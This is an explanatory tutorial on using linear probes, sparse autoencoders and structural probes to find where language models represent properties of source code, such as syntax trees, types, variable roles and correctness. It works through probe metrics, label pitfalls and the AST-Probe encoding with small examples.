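# Probes and sparse autoencoders for locating representations of code in language models

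## Hidden states, syntax trees and what it means to locate a representation

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Models trained on source code can complete, translate and repair programs. Some researchers study where these models represent properties of a program, such as how its parts nest, what type a value has, what a variable is used for, or whether the code is correct. They mainly use two tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one chosen property from the numbers the model computes internally. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks those numbers up into many components, which a person then tries to name.

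Locating a representation means stating where it is (at which token, after which layer, along which direction) and giving evidence for that claim.

### Tokens and the syntax tree

The following Python program adds up the numbers in a list:

```python
total = 0
for x in items:
    total += x
```

Python and a language model split this text differently. Python's lexer, the first stage of its parser, follows the grammar and produces eleven tokens, not counting the markers it adds for line ends and indentation: `total`, `=`, `0`, `for`, `x`, `in`, `items`, `:`, `total`, `+=` and `x`. A model's tokenizer instead merges characters that often occur together in its training text. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) point out that Python always splits `x+1` into three tokens, however it is spaced, while a model's tokenizer may split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial` but keep `factorial` whole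 if a space follows the dot. These differences in tokenization affect the model's behaviour. When Li and colleagues changed only spacing or naming style, the output of the best model they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, flipped between passing and failing its tests in 6.09% of the affected cases.

Punctuation is especially troublesome because it often shares a token with other characters. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), a study of token boundaries, found that punctuation in code was part of a longer token at least half the time with every tokenizer except that of Google's Gemma models, where the rate was 16.98%. In the loop above, the colon and the line break after it may well form one token.

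After lexing, the parser builds an abstract syntax tree (AST), which shows how the parts of the program nest. Using the node names of Python's *ast* module, the tree for the loop looks like this:

```
Module
  Assign
    target: Name total (Store)
    value:  Constant 0
  For
    target: Name x (Store)
    iter:   Name items (Load)
    body:
      AugAssign
        target: Name total (Store)
        op:     Add
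        value:  Name x (Load)
```

The syntax tree omits spaces and colons but keeps the nesting. The name `x` occurs twice, once receiving a value (Store) and once supplying one (Load). The parser marks the last `total` as Store even though `+=` also reads the old value. Labels taken from a parser follow the parser's definition of a property, which may differ slightly from a programmer's.

### One vector for each token after each layer

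A model turns every token into a vector, its embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the token's hidden state. The smallest model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) is an open model with 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. If its tokenizer splits the loop into 15 tokens, the model produces 15 × 26 = 390 hidden states for the three lines of code, or 898,560 numbers, not counting the embeddings.

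A token's hidden states at different layers are closely related because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. The hidden state after layer 10 is therefore the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to 10 have added. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token's stream into another's, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately.

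In models that generate text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. At the first `total` in the loop, the model has not yet processed `+=`, so no hidden state there can reflect that the program goes on to accumulate. A probe might still predict the accumulation correctly at that point, because programmers often name such variables `total`.

Even though each layer only adds to the residual stream, adding a vector at layer 10 need not change the stream at layer 20 by that same vector. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the layers in between respond nonlinearly to the changed vector, so their own contributions change too. Researchers therefore need to measure how an added vector affects the output each time.

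### Directions and superposition

The individual numbers in a hidden state need not be meaningful on their own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the space of hidden states along which a property may vary. They read the property by taking the dot product of the hidden state and the direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

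Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the direction for "this name receives a value" were (0.6, 0.8). A hidden state of (2, 1) would give 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and (−1, 0.5) would give −0.2. With a cut-off of 1, only the first would be classified as representing a name that receives a value.

The idea is that a hidden state is roughly a sum of directions, one for each concept present, scaled by how strongly that concept applies. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an image network, where the vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball is close to the vector for a picture with both.

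A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a model of code and prose can presumably use many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies how a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The concepts' directions then have to overlap, so reading one concept also picks up a little of the others, an effect called interference.

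Three arrows on a sheet of paper can illustrate the trade-off. Each has length 1, and they start from the same point, spaced 120° apart. They stand for "loop variable", "inside a comment" and "return value". The dot product of any two is −0.5.

- If only "loop variable" is present, the hidden state is the first arrow, and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the truth exactly.
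- If two concepts are present, their readings drop to 0.5 each and the third stays at zero. Both are still visible, at half strength.
- If all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the hidden state is the same as for none of them.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to show that recovery depends on how often concepts occur together. The small networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues behaved consistently with this. When a network had to store five common concepts in two dimensions, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the concepts were rare, it stored more of them at overlapping angles. These were toy networks on artificial data, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

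Thousands of directions can fit in a large space with much less overlap than three directions in a plane. Shi and colleagues cite a formula that gives a lower bound on the largest overlap between any two directions in a set. The bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, as in the drawing, and 0.019 for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions. Directions learned in training may overlap much more than this.

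Superposition also limits what a dot product can recover. Shi and colleagues place two concepts in opposite directions on a single line. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, a rule that sets negative readings to zero recovers about 99% of the variation in each concept. The best linear rule recovers 50%, however rare the concepts are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a property.

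### Probes, autoencoders and interventions

A linear probe learns a direction from labelled examples, so it can find only properties that the researcher chose to label. The researcher runs programs through the model, stores the hidden states and labels each one. For the property "this name receives a value", both occurrences of `total` and the first `x` get a yes, and `items` and the last `x` get a no. Without changing the model, the researcher then fits a weight for each number in the hidden state, plus an offset, so that the weighted sum is high for yes and low for no. Hernández López, Sánchez Cuadrado and colleagues (2022) explain in *AST-Probe* that if the probe does well on programs it has not seen, researchers take this as evidence that the hidden states encode the property.

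An SAE is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few active units out of many. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) chose this design in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* with superposition in mind. If a hidden state is a sum of a few directions from a large set, a network trained to rebuild it from a few units may find those directions. Each unit, with its activation and its direction, is an SAE feature. A person or another language model looks at the text on which the feature is active and proposes a name. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues found was active only on apostrophes.

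In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state while the model runs and record what happens to the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, and ablation removes a direction or a component. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe feature, the score for "s" as the next token fell the most, as one would expect if the model used the feature to continue words like "let's".

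### Three questions to keep apart

A claim that a model "represents" loop variables can mean at least three different things:

- Can the property be read from the hidden states?
- Does the model have a direction of its own for the property?
- Does the model use that direction when it produces its output?

A probe can detect a property accurately even if the model has no separate direction for it. Suppose a model has one direction for "inside the header of a `for` loop" and another for "name that receives a value", but no separate direction for loop variables. A probe for "loop variable" could still score very well by adding the two together. Even if the model does have a separate direction for loop variables, it might be a by-product of other computations that no later layer uses. Only an intervention can provide evidence about whether later layers use the direction, and its effect needs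 to be compared with the effects of changes of the same size in random directions.

Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, with six levels of claim. The lowest is that some method predicts the property better with the hidden state than without it. The middle levels distinguish between recovering the property's value, identifying the direction in which the model represents it, and showing that intervening on that direction changes the model's behaviour. The highest is that an account of the computation correctly predicts behaviour it was not fitted to.

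The distinction matters in practice. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied the roles of variables, such as the "gatherer", which accumulates values as `total` does in the loop. They asked nearly the same three questions, except that their second was how much of the information an SAE retains. Probes read the roles well, and single SAE features did clearly worse. Steering models towards a role often changed the variable's role in the generated code but also broke the code. Role changes in code that passed its tests were not clearly more common than under random steering.

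### Why code suits this work

Probing and checking SAE features both require many labels. For ordinary language, people usually have to decide whether a sentence is ironic or which noun a pronoun refers to, and annotators disagree. For code, software can do much of this labelling. A parser gives the syntax, a type checker gives the types, and a test suite checks whether a program works. Vasson and colleagues labelled the roles of 1,737,758 variables in 126,926 files by writing rules that analyse source files without running them.

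Code also makes it easy to change one thing at a time, which researchers call a counterfactual edit. Replacing `total += x` with `total = x` turns `total` from a gatherer into a variable that holds only the latest value. On the list 2, 3, 4, its final value changes from 9 to 4, which anyone can check by running the program. A real representation of the variable's role should change with the edit, but the output of a probe that has only learned that variables named `total` tend to accumulate will not.

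Automatic labels also have faults. Tests cover only the inputs somebody wrote down. Static rules miss unusual ways of writing a familiar pattern, and in Vasson and colleagues' data, a variable the rules missed could end up among the negative examples.

### AUROC, F1 and the base rate

Papers on probes report results in a few standard measures, and the same classifier can look excellent on one and useless on another. Much depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the property is present.

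AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the base rate.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right, and recall, the share of true cases that it finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the result depends on the base rate. Suppose the property is "this token lies inside a function body" and 900 of 1,000 tokens have it. A classifier that always predicts yes has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95, although it has learned nothing and its AUROC is 0.5. If only 100 of the 1,000 tokens had the property, the same classifier would have an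 F1 of 0.18. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the base rate and the score for constant guessing.

AUROC also has a limitation, because it measures only ranking and ignores where the cut-off lies. Vasson and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.913, depending on the model, on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The researchers then tested the probes on edited programs in which the variable had lost its role. The probes ranked the original above its edited version in 81.3% to 87.7% of pairs. With the cut-off fixed beforehand, however, they still assigned the lost role to 68% to 71% of the edited versions.

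### How the field developed, and which models it studies

Researchers adopted probing for code from the study of natural language, where Hewitt and Manning showed in 2019 that a linear transformation of word vectors could recover the grammatical tree of a sentence. Karmakar and Robbes were the first to probe models of code, in 2021, with four tasks that included predicting a program's length and its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through it. In 2022, Hernández López and colleagues recovered whole syntax trees from five models. Cunningham and colleagues were among the first to apply SAEs to language models, in 2023. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) applied SAEs and steering to the correctness of code.

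The models in these studies are mostly open ones with about 1 to 30 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training. Some early work used smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, worked mainly with models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. Vasson and colleagues used five open models of 2 to 12 billion, and the family in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) runs from 1 to 27 billion. Most studies use open models because reading and changing hidden states requires access to the weights, which a text interface does not provide. Researchers at the companies that own closed models can apply the same methods to them, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiments.

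## Choosing what to look for, the labels and the place to read

Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to decide which property to look for, where the labels will come from, at which token and layer to read, and which examples to compare. The same decisions come up with an SAE once someone wants to check whether a feature matches a named property. A poor choice at this stage can produce a high score for the wrong reason. The loop from the previous section serves as the example throughout:

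```python
total = 0
for x in items:
    total += x
```

### Where the labels come from

Labels for syntax come from a parser. Tree-sitter, an open-source parsing library, is a common choice because it returns a tree even for code that contains errors. In the loop, tree-sitter marks `total = 0` as an assignment and `total += x` as an augmented assignment. It marks every occurrence of `total`, `x` and `items` only as an identifier, so a researcher has to use their positions in the tree to work out which names receive a value. The tree also doesn't show whether both occurrences of `total` refer to the same variable, which depends on the language's scoping rules.

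A type checker such as mypy works out the types of Python values without running the program. If `items` holds 1.5 and 2.5, mypy labels `total` an integer because of the line `total = 0` and reports an error at `total += x`, but when Python runs the loop, `total` ends up as the floating-point number 4.0. If `items` is a function parameter with no declared type, mypy gives both `items` and `x` the type Any, which is compatible with everything. Researchers can drop values typed Any, but the remaining code is then unusually well annotated.

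A syntax tree alone doesn't show data flow, meaning which values a value depends on. A code property graph combines the tree with the order in which statements can run and with links from each value to the places that use it. For the loop, the graph links `items` to `x`, `x` to `total += x`, and `total += x` to itself on the next pass. Vasson and colleagues wrote their rules for variable roles over such graphs. If `range(5)` replaces `items`, the line `total += x` stays the same, but the rules change `total` from a gatherer to a "stepper" because its values are predictable from the start.

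To check the rules, a human annotator labelled 660 variables without seeing the rules' output. The annotator agreed with 85.5% of the roles that the rules assigned. The rules found 67.8% of the roles that the annotator assigned, but only 46.7% for variables that hold the latest value. The sample deliberately included many variables that the rules had probably missed, so these figures do not describe the whole corpus. The parser reported errors in 16,784 of the 126,926 files, about 13%.

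Most researchers label code as correct if it passes a set of tests, but faulty code can pass too. Suppose a faulty version of the loop has `total = x` as its third line, and the tests use the lists [5], [0, 7] and []. The loop passes because it returns the correct sums, 5, 7 and 0, but on [2, 3, 4] it returns 4 instead of 9. MBPP, the set of short Python exercises on which Vasson and colleagues tested steering, has three tests per problem, so "correct" there means "passed three tests".

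A good solution can also fail a test suite. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, labelled 444 programming tasks by whether a model's first attempt passed the tests. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so a good solution cut off at that limit would count as a failure.

Researchers can also create labels by introducing errors into code. In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) misspelled type names, such as `flaot` for `float`, and trained probes to detect the altered methods. They classed this as a test of semantics. However, a misspelling also produces unusual tokens, which a probe can detect without any information about types. Probes on BERT, a model trained only on English text, reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

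### Matching labels to tokens

A parser labels words and tree nodes, but a model has one hidden state per token. When the tokenizer splits a name, the researcher has to decide how to represent the whole name. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, averaged the hidden states of the name's tokens, such as `get` and `Status` if the tokenizer split `getStatus` that way. For a property of a whole function, they averaged over all its tokens.

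Averaging over a name's tokens can dilute a property that shows up at only one of them. Suppose a name has four tokens, and the dot product with the property's direction is 0 at the first three and 2.0 at the last. The averaged vector gives 0.5, which falls below a cut-off of 1. In a left-to-right model, only the last of the name's tokens comes after the model has processed the full name, so reading there is often better. In models that attend in both directions, every token can carry information about the whole name.

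A token can also cover too much. If the colon and the line break in the loop share a token, both labels apply to one hidden state. Mistakes here could be serious, since on nearly every task, accuracy fell more when Troshin and Chirkova masked the punctuation in their examples than when they masked keywords.

A third option is to read at a special token. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, used the summary token that BERT-style models place before the text. This token can gather information from the whole method, although one vector may not be able to hold all of it. In a left-to-right model, a token at the start can attend only to itself, so its hidden state would be the same for every program. Researchers therefore read left-to-right models at the end of the text.

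Some code models can also fill a gap in the middle of a file. The prompt gives the code before the gap, the code after it, and then a marker, and the model writes the missing code after the marker. The marker is a convenient place to read the model's activations because the model has processed both sides of the gap by then. This works only if the tokenizer treats the marker as a single token, and the spelling varies by model. SantaCoder's markers contain hyphens, while those of the later StarCoder models contain underscores.

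If the marker is spelled wrong, the tokenizer treats it as ordinary text and may split it into, say, four tokens. The model then receives no signal to fill a gap, and the hidden state taken for the marker's belongs to a fragment such as a closing bracket. A script that assumes one token per marker will also read the wrong positions, nine tokens off after three four-token markers. The probe still returns a score, but that score is not comparable with one from a corrected prompt. Tokenizing the marker on its own and counting the tokens reveals the problem.

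### How much of the program the model has processed

A left-to-right model has processed very little at the first `total`. At the second `total`, it has processed the first two lines, but the third line could still be `total = x`. Even after `+=`, the line could end in `1`, which would make `total` a counter. Until the final `x`, the text doesn't establish that `total` accumulates the items.

Vasson and colleagues dealt with this by inserting a line such as `print(total)` after the statement and reading at the inserted name. This changes the program slightly, so they also fitted probes at the end of the unmodified statement. Probes at these later positions responded far better to edits that changed the variable's role than probes at the variable's name in the original statement.

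The order in which models process code also affects comparisons between them. CodeGPT2, which processes code from left to right, did worse than the other models at detecting a misused variable. Troshin and Chirkova suggest that the code before the variable may not be enough to identify the error.

Sometimes researchers read the hidden state early on purpose. Di Cicco read it at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so the label describes a later outcome and the probe measures how well the hidden state predicts success. It cannot show that the model detects errors in code it has written.

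### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually fit one probe per layer and report the best. If they pick the best layer by its score on the test set, the reported score is too high. Suppose the probes on all 26 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test set has 100 examples. Chance typically shifts each measured score by about 4.6 points up or down, so the best of 26 independent scores would average about 79%. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

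To avoid this, the researcher sets aside a third portion of the data, the validation set. The researcher fits the probes on the training set, picks the layer on the validation set, and scores only that layer on the test set. With few examples, cross-validation can replace the fixed validation set. Di Cicco split the 444 tasks at random 50 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split, Di Cicco chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation within the training portion, then scored it on the test portion. The average AUROC was 0.881.

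Layer 30 was chosen in 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, and each of the other six layers in at least two. In a separate comparison, all eight layers had a cross-validated AUROC between 0.873 and 0.878. These differences are too small to locate the property at layer 30. Di Cicco also examined only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, so the experiment does not show whether an earlier layer would do as well.

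Vasson and colleagues fixed four layers per model in advance and averaged over them instead of choosing one. This prevents selection on the test set, although the average may understate the best layer's performance.

### Pairs, edits and new names

If the negative examples differ from the positive ones in some obvious way, a probe can learn that difference instead of the property. A randomly chosen variable might be a constant outside any loop, and a probe could then separate it from `total` just by detecting loops. Vasson and colleagues paired each positive example with a variable of the same programming language and kind of declaration that lacked the role. Among the candidates, they preferred those with similar names and surroundings, such as a similar number of loops and function calls. For `total`, a matched negative could be `names` in this loop from another file:

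```python
names = []
for x in items:
    names.append(x)
```

Matching also helps with correctness. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared the hidden states of correct and incorrect code for the same programming task, so differences in task difficulty could not explain the result. Di Cicco had only one attempt per task, so could not make this comparison. Prompt length alone predicted success in Di Cicco's data with an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden-state value that varied linearly with prompt length, the probe still reached 0.842. Its predictions could still depend on task difficulty in other ways.

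Editing a single program allows a stricter comparison. The table shows the result of running the loop on the list 2, 3, 4 with five versions of its third line. It also shows the outputs of two hypothetical probes, one that has learned to detect only `+=` and one that has learned to detect only the name `total`.

| Third line | Final value | Accumulates the items? | Probe for `+=` | Probe for the name |
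|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total += x` | 9 | yes | yes | yes |
| `total = total + x` | 9 | yes | no | yes |
| `total = x` | 4 | no | no | yes |
| `total += 1` | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| `v += x`, with `total` renamed throughout | 9 | yes | yes | no |

The usual counterfactual edit, `total = x`, would not show that a probe detects only the `+=` operator. A counterfactual edit that keeps the operator, such as `total += 1`, would show this, as would a rewrite that drops the operator and keeps the role. Changing the variable's name to a neutral one shows whether a probe detects only the name, but the new name may take up more tokens, which changes where the probe reads.

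Edits need checking too. Vasson and colleagues had language models review theirs, and the models rejected three of the 333 in the final batch. One had left the role intact, and the other two had started from a variable with a wrong label.

### Keeping copies on one side of the split

Programmers copy code, so the same loop may occur in hundreds of files. If one copy is in the training set and another in the test set, a probe can score well by memorizing it. Edited and renamed copies therefore belong in the same set as the original. Vasson and colleagues merged identical files, grouped files that contained detected clones, and assigned each whole group to training, validation or test. They did not keep whole repositories together, so a project's habits of naming and style may still have raised the probes' scores.

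A probe can also memorize the labels of individual words it saw in training, such as `for`, which is always a control-flow keyword. In INSPECT, Karmakar and Robbes therefore divided the keywords of each class between the training and test sets. In their example, the probe trains on `int`, `double`, `char` and `boolean` and has to recognize `float` and `short` as the same kind of word.

### What early probes found easy and hard

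The four probing tasks of Karmakar and Robbes (2021) gave a first indication of which properties probes read well. With 10,000 examples per task, their best probe identified a token's node type in the syntax tree, out of 20 types, with 92.55% accuracy. The best score for cyclomatic complexity, which had ten classes, was 46.7%. Probes on BERT scored only slightly lower, at 89.9% and 42.65%.

INSPECT extended this to eight code models of 84 to 223 million parameters and 15 tasks on Java methods. Each task had the same number of examples in every class, which makes accuracy easy to compare with guessing. The table gives accuracies in percent for ten of the tasks.

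| Property | Guessing | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type name is misspelled | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 |
| Length of the method, in five ranges | 20 | 81.3 | 88.5 |
| Kind of identifier | 25 | 67.8 | 79.5 |
| Kind of keyword, operator or symbol | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 |
| Two neighbouring tokens are swapped | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 |
| One identifier is replaced by another | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 |
| Deepest level of indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 |
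| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 |
| Number of different variables | 10 | 22.5 | 33.7 |
| Number of different operators | 10 | 20.4 | 24.0 |

The probes identified kinds of words easily but struggled with counts and complexity. On the counting and complexity tasks, they recognized zero much better than any other number, so they were better at detecting whether something was present than at counting it. BERT lost to most of the code models on only 7 of the 15 tasks. Karmakar and Robbes set up the counts as classes because longer methods tend to be more complex, so a probe that estimated complexity as a number could score deceptively well from length alone.

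Troshin and Chirkova found a similar divide across eight tasks. Probes on CodeT5, a code model with 220 million parameters, were wrong only 1.4% of the time when predicting whether a variable had been declared, though always answering "declared" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. The hardest task was separating accepted programs from wrong ones among 934 submissions to one programming contest problem. CodeT5's error was 22.8%, and a classifier that used only word counts did nearly as well.

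The gap between the two suites may be partly due to the researchers reading from different positions. Both tested whether one identifier had been replaced by another from the same code, and both included CodeT5. Troshin and Chirkova read at the suspect identifier and got 95.4% accuracy, while Karmakar and Robbes read a single summary token for the whole method and got 62.2%. Their examples also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position. Still, a low score in INSPECT may mean only that the summary token lacks the information.

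Later work has moved to larger structures, such as the whole syntax trees that Hernández López and colleagues recovered, and to code that changes. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) groups hidden states with the same label into clusters and gives each new example the label of its nearest neighbours, without training a classifier. The paper uses this method to compare a transformer with a state space model, which processes sequences without attention. Before further training, the state space model did better on how tokens relate in the syntax tree, but it lost part of that information after training on type prediction.

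*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) applies probes to agents, which edit and test a program over dozens of steps. The labels describe the program at each step, including whether it parses and passes its tests. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 for correctness. They also predicted the results of edits better than chance up to about 25 steps before the agent made them.

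## Recovering a syntax tree with a linear probe

A probe for a single property, such as the kind of an identifier, returns one label per token. A syntax tree relates all the tokens of a program to one another, so researchers must encode the tree as numbers before they can fit a linear probe to it. They adapted their method for code from one for English sentences.

### Tree distance as squared distance

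Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, studied dependency trees, in which each word of a sentence is a node and an edge links it to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. Hewitt's essay explaining the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In its dependency tree, "chef" is one edge away from "was", while "store", the word just before "was", is four edges away.

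The structural probe is a single matrix B, which turns each hidden state h into a new vector Bh. Hewitt and Manning trained B so that squared distances between the new vectors come close to distances in the tree:

```
‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of edges between word i and word j
```

For each sentence, the training loss sums the absolute errors over all pairs of words and divides by the square of the sentence's length, so that long sentences do not dominate. The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree of the probe's distances between every pair of words, which is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance.

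Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and a small example suggests why. If a head word has three dependents, each dependent is 1 edge from the head and 2 edges from the other dependents. With ordinary distances, every two dependents would have to be on exactly opposite sides of the head, which is impossible for three. With squared distances, the head can be at (0, 0, 0) and the dependents at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every squared distance equals the number of edges between the two words.

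Distances alone do not determine which word of a linked pair is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix under which the squared length of a word's transformed vector approximates the word's depth in the tree. The deeper word of the pair is the dependent.

Applied to the language model BERT-large, the probe recovered 82.5% of the undirected edges in a standard collection of parsed newspaper sentences. Linking each word to the next recovered 48.9%, and probing a network with random weights recovered 59.8%. Accuracy stopped improving once B had 64 to 128 output dimensions, although the hidden states had 768 or 1,024.

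*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Maudslay, Valvoda et al., 2020) compared the probe with an ordinary parser that had the same small number of parameters. The parser placed more edges correctly in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. Hewitt and Manning had expected more complex probes to do better, but they wanted to test the strict claim that one linear map makes the distances between all pairs of words match their distances in the syntax tree. Their scores therefore measure the geometry of the hidden states more than how much syntax one could extract from them.

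### Writing a program's tree as three vectors

The tokens in an abstract syntax tree are all leaves. The nodes above them have labels, such as `assignment`, that don't appear in the text. Even two tokens with the same parent are two edges apart, so linking nearby tokens cannot rebuild the tree.

*What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied the distance probe to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two code models with 12 layers. It measured whether the probe ranked pairs of tokens by distance in the same order as the syntax tree. For Python, the rank correlation rose from 0.60 for CodeBERT's embeddings to 0.85 after layer 5, and GraphCodeBERT reached 0.86. The probe ordered the distances well, but it could not label the tree's nodes above the tokens.

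AST-Probe, the method of Hernández López and colleagues, recovers the labels too. It uses an encoding that Shen and colleagues had developed in 2018 for parsing sentences. The example in the AST-Probe paper contains these two lines:

```python
selected = element
break
```

Their syntax tree, with the tokens as leaves, is:

```
block
  expression_statement
    assignment
      selected
      =
      element
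  break_statement
    break
```

The first step turns this into a binary tree, in which every node above the tokens has exactly two children:

- A node with only one child merges with that child, so `expression_statement` and `assignment` become one node.
- A node with more than two children gets an extra node, marked ∅, that groups some of them. Here it groups `=` and `element`.
- A chain of nodes that ends in a single token disappears, and the token takes over its label. The token `break` now has the label `break_statement`.

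The result keeps all the information in the original:

```
block
  expression_statement-assignment
    selected
    ∅
      =
      element
  break  (label: break_statement)
```

The second step extracts three vectors, d, c and u, from the binary tree. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, d holds the height of the lowest node that covers both, and c holds that node's label.

| Neighbouring tokens | d | c |
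|---|---|---|
| `selected` and `=` | 2 | expression_statement-assignment |
| `=` and `element` | 1 | ∅ |
| `element` and `break` | 3 | block |

The vector u has one entry per token, which holds any label that the token took over. Here the first three entries are empty and the last is `break_statement`. The four tokens thus give three entries in d, three in c and four in u.

Line 16 of the paper's Algorithm 1 mistakenly appends d_r, the heights from the right-hand part of the tree, instead of c_r, the labels. In the example, the printed version would give c = (expression_statement-assignment, 1, block), with a height where the ∅ belongs.

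### Back from the vectors to the tree

Decoding cuts the list of tokens at the largest value of d, then does the same within each part until only single tokens are left. For d = (2, 1, 3), it goes as follows:

1. The largest value is 3, between `element` and `break`. The cut separates `selected = element` from `break`, and c labels the node above both parts `block`.
2. The left part has the values (2, 1). The cut at 2 separates `selected` from `= element`, under the label `expression_statement-assignment`.
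3. The last value, 1, separates `=` from `element`, under ∅.
4. The token `break` is alone, and u gives it the label `break_statement`.

Removing ∅ puts `=` and `element` directly under the assignment. Splitting the merged label and putting `break_statement` back above `break` then restores the original tree, an assignment followed by a break. The value at each cut belongs to neither part, and code that keeps it in the left part will repeat the same cut endlessly.

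The decoder uses only the order of the values in d. The vector (20, 5, 21) gives the same tree as (2, 1, 3), so a probe does not have to predict the heights themselves.

### How the probe predicts the three vectors

Hernández López and colleagues assume that syntax occupies a subspace, a smaller flat space inside the space of hidden states. The probe's matrix B has one row for each dimension of this subspace. The rows have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, so Bh gives a token's coordinates inside the subspace and discards everything outside it. The probe makes all its predictions from these coordinates:

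- For d, it takes the squared distance between two neighbouring tokens.
- For c, it subtracts the second token's vector from the first and takes the dot product of the result with one learned vector per label. The label with the highest score wins.
- For u, it does the same with the vector of a single token and a second set of label vectors.

With 768-dimensional hidden states and a 128-dimensional subspace, B has 98,304 numbers, and each label adds 128.

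Suppose the subspace had two dimensions and the probe placed `selected` at (0, 0), `=` at (1.2, 0.6), `element` at (1.8, 0.8) and `break` at (2.8, 1.8). The squared distances between neighbouring tokens are 1.8, 0.4 and 2.0. They rank in the same order as (2, 1, 3), so decoding them gives the right structure.

Training adds up three losses and a penalty. The loss for d compares every two positions i and j in the vector:

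```
loss for d = sum over pairs of max(0, 1 − s × (pᵢ − pⱼ))
```

Here p is the predicted value, and s is 1 if the true height at i is greater than at j and −1 if it is smaller. A pair has zero loss once its two predictions are in the right order and at least 1 apart. In the example, this is true of 1.8 and 0.4, and of 0.4 and 2.0. The values 1.8 and 2.0 are in the right order but only 0.2 apart, so their loss is 0.8, and training would keep pushing them apart even though the tree is already right. Pairs with equal heights add a constant to the loss, so they don't affect training.

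The losses for c and u are cross-entropies, which are standard for choosing among labels. The probe converts the label scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. If three labels score 2, 1 and 0 and the first is correct, its probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41.

The penalty keeps the rows of B at right angles. It multiplies B by its transpose, subtracts the identity matrix, and sums the squares of the entries. For rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6, the penalty is 0.72. Hernández López and colleagues multiplied it by 5 to make sure it had an effect. Without the penalty, B could stretch some dimensions and shrink others, as Hewitt and Manning's matrix can, and the size of the subspace would be much less meaningful.

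### Counting the nodes that the probe gets right

To compare a predicted tree with the true one, Hernández López and colleagues list each tree's constituents. A constituent is a node's label together with the first and last token it covers. Their example tree has four:

| True constituent | In the predicted tree? |
|---|---|
| block, from `selected` to `break` | yes |
| expression_statement, from `selected` to `element` | yes |
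| assignment, from `selected` to `element` | no, the label is augmented_assignment |
| break_statement, covering `break` | no |

Two of the predicted tree's three constituents are correct, so its precision is 2/3. The true tree has four constituents, so recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57.

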